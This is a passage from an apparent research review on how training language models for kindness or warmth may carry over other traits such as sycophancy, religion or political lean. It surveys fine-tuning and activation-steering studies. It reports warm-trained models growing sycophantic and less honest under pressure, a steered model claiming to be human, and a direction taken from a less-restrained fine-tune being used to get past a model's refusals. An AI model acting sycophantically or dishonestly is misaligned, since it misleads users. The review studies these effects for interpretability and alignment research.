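Training for warmth is even closer to training for kindness. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) predicted that a model trained to write warmly would also become less accurate, because in human writing warm language often appears where people soften the truth to protect a relationship. Their reasoning is very similar to the argument that a model picks up traits together.

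The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. All but the smallest warm model still did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals.

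As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold style and trained three of the models on them. The cold models did about as well as the original models or better. They conclude that warmth, not fine-tuning in general, caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Cold rewriting also makes answers more concise and direct, which might protect accuracy, so they added a copy trained on the original ChatGPT replies. They used nearly ten times as many conversations and three smaller models.

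Training on the unaltered replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% correct to 65% after either kind of training. On a trivia test, Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower after training on warm replies than after training on unaltered ones, but a DeepSeek model scored 9 points higher. The copies trained on warm replies were not consistently more sycophantic either. Shi and colleagues think the losses came mainly from training on long, casual conversations and then testing on short factual questions.

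One of their results is less favourable to warmth. They also trained models on 4,803 questions closer to the tests, once with uniformly warm answers and once with a tone to suit each subject. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm copies scored 9 to 23 points lower than the original models. Two of the copies with a varied tone scored 8 and 6 points lower than the originals, and the third scored 20 points higher. Both sets of copies were trained on the same questions, so the warmer answers probably made these models less honest under pressure, even if they did little harm to the models' knowledge.

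A study of whether kindness training changes religion or politics would need the same kind of unaltered copy.

### Training a whole character

Companies usually train several traits together. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, made a public version of the process and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each model to be one of 11 characters, including sarcastic, sycophantic, poetic and "loving" ones. The loving character is gentle, validates feelings and deeply loves all living beings.

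For each character, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered users' questions while following these statements, and the model in training answered the same questions without them. Direct preference optimization then taught the model in training to prefer the larger model's answers. Next, the model wrote about its own character 10,000 times, held 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on all of this text as well.

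The researchers measured what had changed from the models' choices rather than their descriptions of themselves. They offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming it. Another model then guessed from the reply which trait it had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank the traits. Models trained to be loving moved towards gentleness and contemplation and away from arrogance.

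The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three were trained as the same character. The models come from different companies and learned from different text, yet they filled in the details of a short description in similar ways. A shared stereotype of each character could explain this, but so could the training data, because one larger model wrote the preferred answers for all three.

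Other traits could carry over through the self-descriptions. One prompt asks the model to write a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, covering its beliefs and values. If a loving model mentioned a spiritual outlook in even a few of its biographies, the next round of training would strengthen that outlook. The transcripts are public, so a researcher could compare how often the loving and sarcastic models mention religion.

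### The missing kindness experiment

No known experiment trains a model only to be kind and then measures its religion, politics or gender. The closest substitute uses prompts instead of training. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of answers to a moral questionnaire, told the models that these answers described their own outlook, and had them take the Political Compass Test. The answers endorsed a moral value such as care in one condition and rejected it in the other.

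Endorsing care instead of rejecting it moved the models an average of 5.8 points to the economic left and 3.7 points towards social libertarianism, on scales that run from −10 to 10. At least 10 of the 12 models moved left on economics. Respect for authority moved them 2.9 points to the economic right and 6.8 points towards authoritarianism. Both directions match the surveys of people.

In surveys, conservatism is more than twice as strongly correlated with concern for authority as with concern for care, but training models on either trait shifted their politics by about the same amount overall. The models may have exaggerated the link between care and liberal politics, as people do when they imagine a typical liberal. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of kindness, because it is between a caring character and one who rejects care, and an ordinary assistant doesn't start out rejecting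 care.

These results give a reason to expect kindness training to move a model politically left, but they don't establish it. The prompts contained explicit moral principles, unlike a kind reply to someone who has lost their keys. The economics experiment also showed that prompting a model doesn't always predict the effect of training it.

A proper experiment would start with an open base model trained only to answer questions, because a commercial assistant has already been trained to be kind. The researchers would collect ordinary requests, such as those about spreadsheets, recipes and lost luggage, and remove any about politics, religion, gender or animals. They would then train several copies of the model on these requests, each with a different version of the replies.

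| Copy | Replies | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Compassionate and encouraging | |
| Unaltered | The original replies | The effect of fine-tuning on these conversations |
| Casual | Relaxed and chatty, but indifferent to the user's feelings | Informal style |
| Polite | Courteous and restrained, without much sympathy | The part of agreeableness that goes with conservatism in people |

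The casual copy is necessary because the usual way of making replies warm also makes them casual. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reprints the warmth study's rewriting instruction, which is to reply like "someone's closest and most supportive friend". The rewriting model must keep the facts and add little length, but it must also be informal, say "we" and validate the user's feelings. The informality alone could change the politics of a copy trained on such replies. The rewriting model should also be unrelated to the one being trained, to avoid subliminal learning.

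The researchers would ask every copy the same questions about religion, politics and gender, with the usual checks for agreement, sycophancy and the order of the options. They would also ask for everyday advice and use questions about hobbies as a control.

Each copy should also exist in several versions, trained separately, because the expected effect is small. If separately trained versions of the same copy differ from one another with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and there are $m$ versions of each, the difference between two kinds of copy has a standard error of

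$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

With $\sigma=0.03$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and five versions of each, the standard error is about 0.019, so the experiment could detect a shift of roughly 0.04. With only one version of each, the standard error would be 0.042, and the experiment could easily miss that shift.

If only the kind copy moved, and in the direction the researchers had predicted from the base model's associations, kindness would be the likely cause. If the unaltered copy moved just as far, the cause would be the conversations or fine-tuning itself.

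A rougher version needs no training, because Maiya and colleagues have released all their characters. Anyone could ask the loving, sarcastic and poetic models the same questions about God, taxes and gender. The loving character already includes love for all living beings, so its views on animals would reveal little, but its short description doesn't mention a church or a political party.

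## What measurements inside models show about linked traits

Researchers can check whether two traits are linked inside an open model by finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with each trait and measuring how much the two patterns overlap. Tests of the model's answers can show only that the traits changed together.

### Finding a trait direction

After each layer, a language model's internal state is a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If the points for kind answers lie in one part of the space and the points for unkind answers lie in another, the direction for kindness runs from the unkind part to the kind part.

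Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, found directions for ten traits, including compassion and carelessness. They used a method called persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues had introduced in 2025. For each trait, a large model wrote five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for the trait and the other discouraging it. It also wrote forty questions that should bring the trait out. The model under study answered half of the questions under both kinds of instruction while the researchers recorded its internal activity. If $h(x)$ is the average activity at one layer over the words of answer $x$, the direction for kindness is

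$$v_{kind}=\frac{1}{n_{kind}}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{kind}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_{unkind}}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{unkind}}h(x)$$

Whatever the two sets of answers share, such as their grammar and the subjects of the questions, cancels out.

To check that a direction affects behaviour, researchers add it back while the model writes, which is called steering:

$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\,v_{kind}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait. Feng and colleagues tested this on the held-out questions and had another model rate how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 96.2 and the nervousness score from 13 to 96.8.

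Compassion rose only from 90.8 to 97.1, because the assistant was already compassionate. A finished assistant has little room to become kinder, which limits what steering can show about the side effects of kindness. A researcher would learn more by steering a base model, or by suppressing the assistant's kindness and seeing which opinions also change.

A direction found this way includes every difference between the two sets of answers. If the kind answers are also longer or more informal, the direction for kindness will include length or informality. The two sets should therefore differ only in kindness, and the same precaution applies to fine-tuning on warm replies.

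### The Assistant among 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made the largest map of a model's characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive. In each role, a model answered 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. It answered each question under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't play the role, and the researchers averaged the first model's activity over the rest to find the role's position in that model's internal space.

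The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which points are most spread out, then the next most important line, and so on. In all three models, the main line separated fantastical and unconventional characters, such as bards and ghosts, from evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in almost the same order along this line in each model, with correlations above 0.92.

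When the models answered without playing a role, their activity lay almost at the consultants' end of the main line, but somewhere in the middle of the other lines. In Qwen, the line more closely related to kindness was the third, which ran from caregivers, counsellors and healers to hackers and spies. The Assistant was therefore an extreme case of a professional, but not of a caring person. This fits the religious advice that finished assistants give, which also resembled the work of a professional adviser more than the words of a devout friend.

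These positions don't fit well with the idea that training a model to be friendly and open-minded makes it a hippie. In Gemma and Qwen, the bohemian was among the five roles farthest from the consultants' end of the main line. When Lu and colleagues steered models strongly away from the Assistant, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. For example, Llama was supposed to be playing a moderator but described itself as "a guardian of the cosmos".

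Claude's "spiritual bliss" might then be a departure from the Assistant and not an exaggeration of it. In conversations simulated by Lu and colleagues, models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users pressed them about their own awareness or confided emotional problems. Two copies of Claude discussing their own consciousness may have drifted in a similar way. But the study didn't include Claude, and a general tendency to drift doesn't explain why Claude's conversations ended in gratitude and Sanskrit when other models' might have ended differently.

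With milder steering away from the Assistant, Qwen often claimed to be human. As an economist it said it was born in São Paulo, and as a secretary it called itself Evelyn Carter. The name fits the stereotype of a female secretary, which might give an assistant a gender, but the researchers selected this single example and had already told Qwen to be a secretary.

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to keep a model in character. They defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activity when acting as the ordinary assistant minus its average activity when fully playing other roles. Whenever activity along this axis fell below a set level, they raised it back to that level. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious role, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The method stabilises whatever character the Assistant has, so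 it would presumably also preserve any carried-over traits.

### Steering a base model towards the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested whether the Assistant Axis is a product of assistant training or corresponds to something the model had already learned from text. They took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into categories.

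Steering towards the Assistant made both base models more likely to describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and to describe themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. The base models must have learned from text to associate this pattern of activity with helpful people. In a separate test on Gemma, the main directions in the base model were nearly identical to those in the assistant. Both results support the argument that assistant training selects a character from those the model has already learned.

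Religion moved in the opposite direction from the one that a link between kindness and devoutness would predict. In both models, completions about a spiritual or religious purpose became significantly less common. This is the most direct evidence so far that the helpful person in a base model is secular, but it has several weaknesses:

- The religious category combined pastors with psychics, tarot readers and energy healers, so it can't show whether Christianity or New Age spirituality declined.
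- Yoga instructors counted as coaches, and coaches were among the helpful characters that the steering promoted. Some spirituality may have gone uncounted.
- Each completion about a purpose received exactly one label. As therapists became more common, other categories had to shrink.
- The openings asked about a job, and a therapist can also be a regular churchgoer.

The test could not detect a political shift because it had no category for political views, and politicians and activists shared a category with chefs, hairstylists and police officers. Demographic traits were also mixed with other traits in a single category for self-descriptions, which covered "mom", "student", "gamer" and "religious". The study doesn't show whether the therapists were women, what they earned or how they voted. Each completion could run to several hundred words, so rereading them might reveal some of this information.

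Steering Llama towards the Assistant made it less likely to describe itself as creative, curious or open-minded, which suggests that the political effect could be mixed. Surveys link liberal views to both care and openness. If Llama had learned those links, becoming kinder would move it left, but becoming less open would move it right.

The axis also measures traits other than kindness. The traits closest to the Assistant included patient and diplomatic in Llama, calm and methodical in Gemma, and meticulous in Qwen. A change in religion could have been linked to any of these. To isolate kindness, researchers would have to repeat the base-model test with a direction for kindness alone.

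### What an overlap between directions means

Researchers measure the overlap between two directions $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular (or "orthogonal") and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that a direction $k$ for kindness and a direction $p$ for some political view both have length 1, and that their cosine similarity is 0.2. Adding two units of kindness then changes the activity along the political direction by

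$$(2k)\cdot p = 2\times 0.2 = 0.4$$

To a first approximation, the model has moved 0.4 units towards the political view although nobody steered its politics.

An overlap of 0.2 would be far larger than expected between random directions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarities average zero and have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. But trait directions from the same model aren't random, and they may all share something such as emotional tone. A fairer test would compare the overlap between kindness and politics with the overlap between kindness and unrelated traits.

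The model's answers may not change even if its internal activity does. Later layers can cancel a small shift or amplify it. Answers can also change suddenly rather than gradually. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B along a direction for extraversion and had it choose the five of ten statements that suited it best. As they increased the strength, the choices stayed the same and then switched. A shift of 0.4 units might therefore be too small to change any answer.

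A direction can also be better for detecting a trait than for producing it. In the same study, the directions clearly separated adjectives that fit a trait from adjectives that fit its opposite, but steering with them had little effect on open-ended writing. Even perpendicular directions can affect the same answer, because later layers may combine them. Cosine similarity is therefore a reason to test whether behaviour changes, not a substitute for the test.

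### Whether personality directions overlap

Researchers disagree about whether models represent personality traits separately. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found a direction for each of the Big Five traits by taking the difference between the model's average activity for answers high in the trait and for answers low in it, as in the persona-vector method. The answers came from BIG5-CHAT, a public dataset, with 5,000 high and 5,000 low for each trait. The direction for agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, overlapped with those for the other four.

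| Trait | Cosine similarity with agreeableness |
|---|---|
| Openness | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 |

The largest overlap was between openness and extraversion, at 0.68. If the same overlaps hold during training, making the model kinder would also make it somewhat more open and much less anxious. The added openness could then cause a political shift not directly connected to kindness.

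Bhandari and colleagues also report that three lines account for about 96% of the variation among the five directions in Llama 3 8B. This is weaker evidence of a shared structure than it seems. The standard analysis of five points finds at most four lines, so three of them would account for 75% of the variation even if the five directions were all perpendicular to each other and equally long.

Frising and Balcells found nearly perpendicular directions using very different material. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Logan Roy, and used the answers to score each character on the Big Five. They then gave the model each character's description and recorded its activity while it answered unrelated questions. They used linear regression to find the direction in this activity that best predicted scores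 on each trait.

The choice of method could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions $k$ for kindness and $o$ for openness, each of length 1, but the kind answers in a dataset also tend to be slightly more open. Subtracting averages might then give $k+0.2\,o$ as the direction for kindness and $o+0.2\,k$ as the direction for openness. Their cosine similarity would be

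$$\frac{0.2+0.2}{1+0.2^2}=\frac{0.4}{1.04}\approx 0.38$$

This is almost the same as the overlap that Bhandari and colleagues measured, but here it comes entirely from the choice of answers. In principle, regression can discount openness when predicting kindness, if the data include kind people who aren't open. Frising and Balcells partly lost this advantage by averaging the model's activity across all characters with the same score on a trait, because agreeable characters may also be more open on average.

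Errors in measurement have the opposite effect and make directions look more separate than they are. If each estimated direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the true one, and the errors are unrelated, a true overlap of 0.37 will appear as

$$0.6\times 0.6\times 0.37\approx 0.13$$

Two other studies suggest that the examples matter at least as much as the method. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) also used BIG5-CHAT, but they found their directions by training a classifier to tell high answers from low ones, which is a form of regression. Their directions overlapped too, notably those for extraversion and openness. Feng and colleagues subtracted averages, as Bhandari and colleagues did, but used answers that their model wrote under opposite instructions. They describe their directions as approximately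 perpendicular.

| Study | Examples | Method | Overlap between traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | BIG5-CHAT | Difference between averages | Substantial |
| Hoppe and colleagues | BIG5-CHAT | Classifier | Substantial |
| Frising and Balcells | 406 fictional characters | Linear regression on scores | Slight |
| Feng and colleagues | Answers written under opposite instructions | Difference between averages | Mostly slight, with exceptions |

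The two studies that share a dataset agree despite using different methods, but both also worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, so the model could explain the agreement. Testing both datasets with both methods on one model would settle the question. The disagreement is also partly about wording. At a cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, one researcher might call two traits linked and another might call them roughly perpendicular.

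In one of the exceptions that Feng and colleagues found, the directions for "nervous" and "careless" were similar, although the two words belong to different Big Five traits. The researchers suggest that writers often describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy, and that the model learned the association from such text. They did not trace the overlap to particular training documents, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a model could connect kindness with a religion or a political party in the same way.

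### Steering two traits at once

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested how adding two directions together changes a model's answers. It examined 53 traits, including empathy, sycophancy, humour and the Big Five, in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering barely increased it, and steerable if the model showed it less but steering brought it out.

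Most of the caring traits were natural. In a set of traits for teachers, both models were already patient, gentle and respectful. The researchers also asked a psychologist, who had not been told the results, which of 17 therapist traits were desirable. The psychologist approved of seven, and six of those were natural in both models, including empathy and emotional containment. Excessive validation of the patient and overly intimate behaviour were not natural, so the models' default kindness is restrained and professional.

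For the paired test, the researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at a time, using all 171 pairs from a list of 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated the other in 67. In the remaining 40, both became clearly weaker than when the researchers steered towards each alone. All 40 of these pairs consisted of two steerable traits, with no natural ones.

This shows that directions can interfere with each other, but not whether the traits are linked. Two traits can appear in the same answer because they are related and reinforce each other, or because they are unrelated and don't interfere. Testing for a link would require steering the model towards one trait, such as agreeableness, and rating its answers for another, such as openness. The audit also didn't compare these directions with random ones of the same length, so some of the interference may come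 from disturbing the model too much rather than from the particular traits.

Bhandari and colleagues found that steering Ministral 8B towards agreeableness also made it less accurate. Its share of correct answers fell from 83% to 75% on a test of scientific reasoning and from 72% to 67.5% on a test of general knowledge. Steering it away from agreeableness slightly raised both scores. This resembles the finding that models trained to be warm make more mistakes. But it is weak evidence that kindness in particular causes errors, because steering Ministral towards any of the other four traits also lowered its scores, and agreeableness made almost no difference in Llama 3 8B.

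### Forcing the directions apart

If kindness and openness overlap, researchers can try to remove the shared part. They subtract from the direction for kindness whatever lies along the direction for openness:

$$k' = k-(k\cdot o)\,o$$

The new direction is perpendicular to $o$, so adding it no longer moves the model's activity towards openness. With an overlap of 0.37, it keeps $\sqrt{1-0.37^2}$, or about 93%, of its original length.

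When Bhandari and colleagues made all five personality directions perpendicular, steering became substantially weaker, though they give no figures. They suggest that related traits rely on some of the same meanings, and that a direction without those meanings no longer corresponds to anything the model can use. In the end, they made only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5 perpendicular and left smaller overlaps alone, including the one between agreeableness and openness.

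Hoppe and colleagues separated their directions with much less damage by training them one after another. They found the direction for the first trait in the usual way. They then steered the model along that direction by random amounts and included the resulting activity in the training data for the next trait's classifier. That classifier had to work however strongly the model showed the first trait, so it learned to ignore activity that the two traits shared, and the directions overlapped much less.

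They tested the result by trying to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time, which is a difficult combination. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable.

| Llama 3 8B | Extraversion (1–5) | Neuroticism (1–5) | Agreeableness (1–5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
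| Directions trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Training in sequence also worsened perplexity, which rose by almost half. The two studies are compatible because Bhandari and colleagues removed the overlap after finding the directions, while Hoppe and colleagues searched for new directions that worked without it. Linked traits may therefore be separable even when simply subtracting the overlap fails. Neither study tried to separate kindness from a religion or a political view, and traits kept apart during steering may not stay apart when a company trains a model on thousands of kind answers.

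### Adding a political direction

The four Big Five studies measured only personality, and the 53 traits in the audit included no political or religious ones. The roles that Lu and colleagues mapped give a few hints about religion. In Gemma, the prophet was among the roles furthest from the consultants. In Llama, the evangelist was at the same end of one of the minor lines as the altruist and the idealist, opposite the robot and the mathematician. So Llama may associate selflessness with religious fervour, though people also use "evangelist" for someone who promotes a technology.

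Researchers can find a political direction in the same way as any other, by subtracting the average activity for conservative answers from the average for liberal ones. The two sets of answers need to be closely matched in tone and other nonpolitical respects. If the liberal answers sound gentler, the political direction will contain some gentleness and overlap with kindness, even in a model that doesn't associate kind people with liberals. For the same reason, the kind and unkind answers must avoid politics. Words with several meanings could also distort the results, since a direction for right-wing politics might include the physical sense of "right", as with the fork in the road in the economics experiment.

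Many assistants decline to take political sides, which could leave researchers with too few examples of partisan answers. Zeng and colleagues had a similar problem when gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers. They took a direction for evil from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be less restrained, and added it to the original. Adding it at the most effective layer raised the average evil rating of the original model's answers to about 62 out of 100, so a model that refuses to express a trait can still respond to the direction for it. For politics, researchers could take the direction from the base model instead.

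Researchers could also look for political neurons, single units in a model whose activity depends on a text's political content, and check whether kind answers about recipes or lost luggage activate them too. With either neurons or directions, the decisive test is to change the model's kindness and measure its politics. Researchers would add the kindness direction to a base model while it answered political questions, then repeat the test with an equally long direction for an unrelated trait. If only kindness moved the answers to the left, the model would have learned the link from text, before any rater or company had influenced it.

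## How to detect carried-over traits and separate them from the wanted ones

Before developers can remove a trait that came with kindness training, they have to show that the training caused it. Graham and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 on economics and then measured its views on other subjects, developed most of a suitable procedure. It has five steps when adapted to kindness.

### Predict, train, test, prompt and repeat

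The researchers first write down which traits they expect to change, in which direction and by roughly how much. They can get these predictions from the base model, for instance by having it continue many stories about a kind stranger and counting how often the stranger prays or mentions a political party. If they skip this step, they can explain almost any result afterwards. For example, a move to the left would fit the stereotype of compassionate liberals, but a move to the right would fit the politeness of conservatives.

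They then train three copies of one model on the same requests, with kind replies for one copy, unkind for another and neutral for the third. The replies should match in length, factual content and number. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) made a similarly strict comparison by training copies of Qwen3-8B on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, and keeping everything else the same. In debates with simulated users, the original model and the Wikipedia copy were more likely to adopt the views of left-wing users. The Grokipedia copy was more likely to adopt those of right-wing users, especially radical ones. Since the two copies differed only in their training text, the text must have caused the reversal.

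The next step is to test the model on subjects far from its training material. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) shows one way to do this. It trained pairs of models on feedback from mostly Democratic or mostly Republican users, left one issue area out of the training each time, and tested the models only on that area. The paired models still chose different answers to 39.8% of the questions in one prompt format and 33.7% in another. With GPT-OSS, however, the political direction of the differences varied between issues and formats. A study of kindness should therefore report the direction of any change as well as its size.

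The test needs both forced choices, which can be scored without a judge, and open questions, which are closer to what users ask. Debevc and colleagues found that the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly influenced a model's political score, so every copy should get the same mixture. Graham and colleagues warn that their method cannot detect changes in areas nobody thought to test. To catch some of those changes, researchers could give readers unlabelled pairs of everyday answers and ask how the two copies differ.

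The researchers should also put a few of the kind replies into the original model's prompt and see whether its opinions change without any training. Graham and colleagues call the difference between the effects of training and of such a prompt "amplification". Their comparison held up when they presented the examples as earlier turns in the conversation or used answers written by the trained model. Describing a character in the prompt worked less well than giving examples. Telling GPT-4.1 that it was a market-minded economist changed its tone strongly but its ideology less coherently. Debevc and colleagues likewise found that most of their models did not become more authoritarian when told to play an authoritarian left-winger.

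Finally, the researchers train each copy several times and repeat everything with other model families, because an effect in GPT-4.1 may be much weaker in a model such as Gemma.

### An invented example

Suppose that researchers score political answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left) and get the results below. All of the numbers are invented.

| Model | Average score | Change from the original | Change minus the neutral copy's change |
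|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | | |
| Kind copy | 0.59 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Neutral copy | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Unkind copy | 0.53 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

The copy trained to be kind moved 0.09 to the left, but the neutral copy moved 0.06 without any training in kindness, so kindness accounts for only 0.03. The unkind copy ended up to the left of the original model but to the right of the neutral copy, so kindness and unkindness have opposite effects. Without a neutral copy, a researcher might conclude that both make a model left-wing.

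The remaining 0.03 could be chance. If the spread between versions is the same as in the earlier plan for a kindness experiment, then with five versions of each copy, the difference between two kinds of copy has a standard error of about 0.019. The kind copy is then 1.6 standard errors from the neutral copy and 3.2 from the unkind one, so including the unkind copy makes a link between kindness and politics easier to detect. The neutral copy is still the right comparison for measuring the size of the effect, because companies don't start with a cruel assistant. With eight versions of each copy, a difference of 0.03 would be two standard errors.

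### Screening the training examples

After finding a carried-over trait, developers can look for the training examples that produced it, but a search for political words may find nothing. Graham and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 62 business and finance questions, such as those on pricing and revenue forecasts, with answers that leaned slightly left or right. This training shifted the copies' views on other subjects about three quarters as far as the more openly ideological economics training did.

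Trait directions offer a way to screen for associations instead of words. Let $v$ be the direction for an unwanted trait, which researchers find by comparing a model's internal activity with and without that trait. For each request $x$, they record the model's average activity $h$ over the reply in the training data and over the reply the model would have written itself. The example's score is

$$d(x)=\frac{\big(h(x,y_{\text{data}})-h(x,y_{\text{own}})\big)\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

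A high score means the training reply is further along the unwanted direction than the model's own reply, so developers might remove or rewrite the training reply.

Two findings suggest that this could work. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* cites earlier research in which a shift in a model's activity towards a persona direction predicted a change in its behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that directions extracted early in text-prediction training still steer the finished assistant, so developers could prepare the screen before assistant training begins. Neither paper screened kind replies for politics or religion.

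Screening may also remove some of the kindness. If the directions for kindness and liberal politics overlap, a reply that is much kinder than the model's own will score as more liberal, even if it is about something nonpolitical like lost luggage. Screening would then be most likely to remove the kindest replies. Researchers could first make the political direction perpendicular to the kindness direction, but Bhandari and colleagues found that doing this to personality directions weakened them.

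### Kind people of every party and faith

Developers could instead add examples that break the association. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, a kind answer was evidence for an opinion only because people who held that opinion gave kind answers more often than everyone else. If the training data showed equally kind Baptists, Muslims, atheists, socialists and conservatives, a kind answer would no longer be evidence for any of these identities.

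The model can learn that kind people vary only if the data shows who they are. But an assistant that mentions its church while explaining a spreadsheet would annoy many users. Developers could avoid this by putting the variety into stories and documents about other people and keeping the assistant's own replies neutral.

A balanced mixture also might not produce a neutral assistant. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40% of the time. By analogy, an assistant trained on kind people of many faiths might profess different faiths in different conversations, some more often than others.

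Training examples written by a model may also introduce new stereotypes. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, had eight models take the Political Compass Test as people of different backgrounds, and scored the answers from −1 (left) to 1 (right). When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as a white person, its economic score was 0.61 further right than usual. Llama 4's economic score did not change for any ethnic group. A developer who asked a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash to write kind replies as people of varied backgrounds could train the assistant on such stereotypes. Real writing by people from each group would be safer, though harder to collect.

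### Mixing in the model's own answers

Adding ordinary helpful replies to slanted data only partly prevented the political shifts that Graham and colleagues measured. Replies from the original model may work better. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a habit inspired by a real incident. OpenAI had rewarded metaphors about creatures in a "nerdy" persona, and its chatbot began mentioning goblins outside that persona.

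Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins when its instructions began "You are a helpful assistant". The model also mentioned them in 39.4% of its answers under other instructions. When the researchers added answers to the training data that the model had written before this training, with no special instructions, that figure fell to 4.0%, while the model still mentioned goblins about as often under the original instruction.

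The researchers attribute this to a default persona that affects the model's behaviour whatever its instructions are. Across 120 trained models, the more closely the training instructions resembled the default persona, the further the learned habits tended to spread. This is a problem for kindness training, because companies train the default persona itself and want its kindness to appear everywhere.

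Developers could mix the original model's answers to questions about religion and politics into the kindness training, so that the training leaves those opinions unchanged. But this would also preserve any lean the original model had. If its old answers were cold, the assistant might stay cold with users who ask about God or immigration.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

In inoculation prompting, developers keep the training replies unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the trait they don't want. They train the model with this instruction and remove it afterwards. The method relies on the reasoning Marks and colleagues apply to insecure code, that a requested reply is weaker evidence of the writer's character.

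In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model used both habits on other subjects too. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

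The method also worked when the training replies didn't openly show the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and found that this made them somewhat malicious in general. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially reduced the malice, and the models kept their odd tastes. Kind replies about recipes might similarly imply a religion they never mention.

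To separate kindness from Buddhism, developers would therefore use an instruction such as "You are a devout Buddhist", not "Be kind". Asking for kindness would make the replies less informative about character, but it would probably also stop the assistant from being kind by default, just as asking for capitals stopped GPT-4.1 from using them. Wichers and colleagues tested a closer pair of traits in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained a model on playful, brief replies with an instruction asking for brevity, and it kept nearly all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. In some other cases, the model ended up showing less of the unwanted trait than before training.

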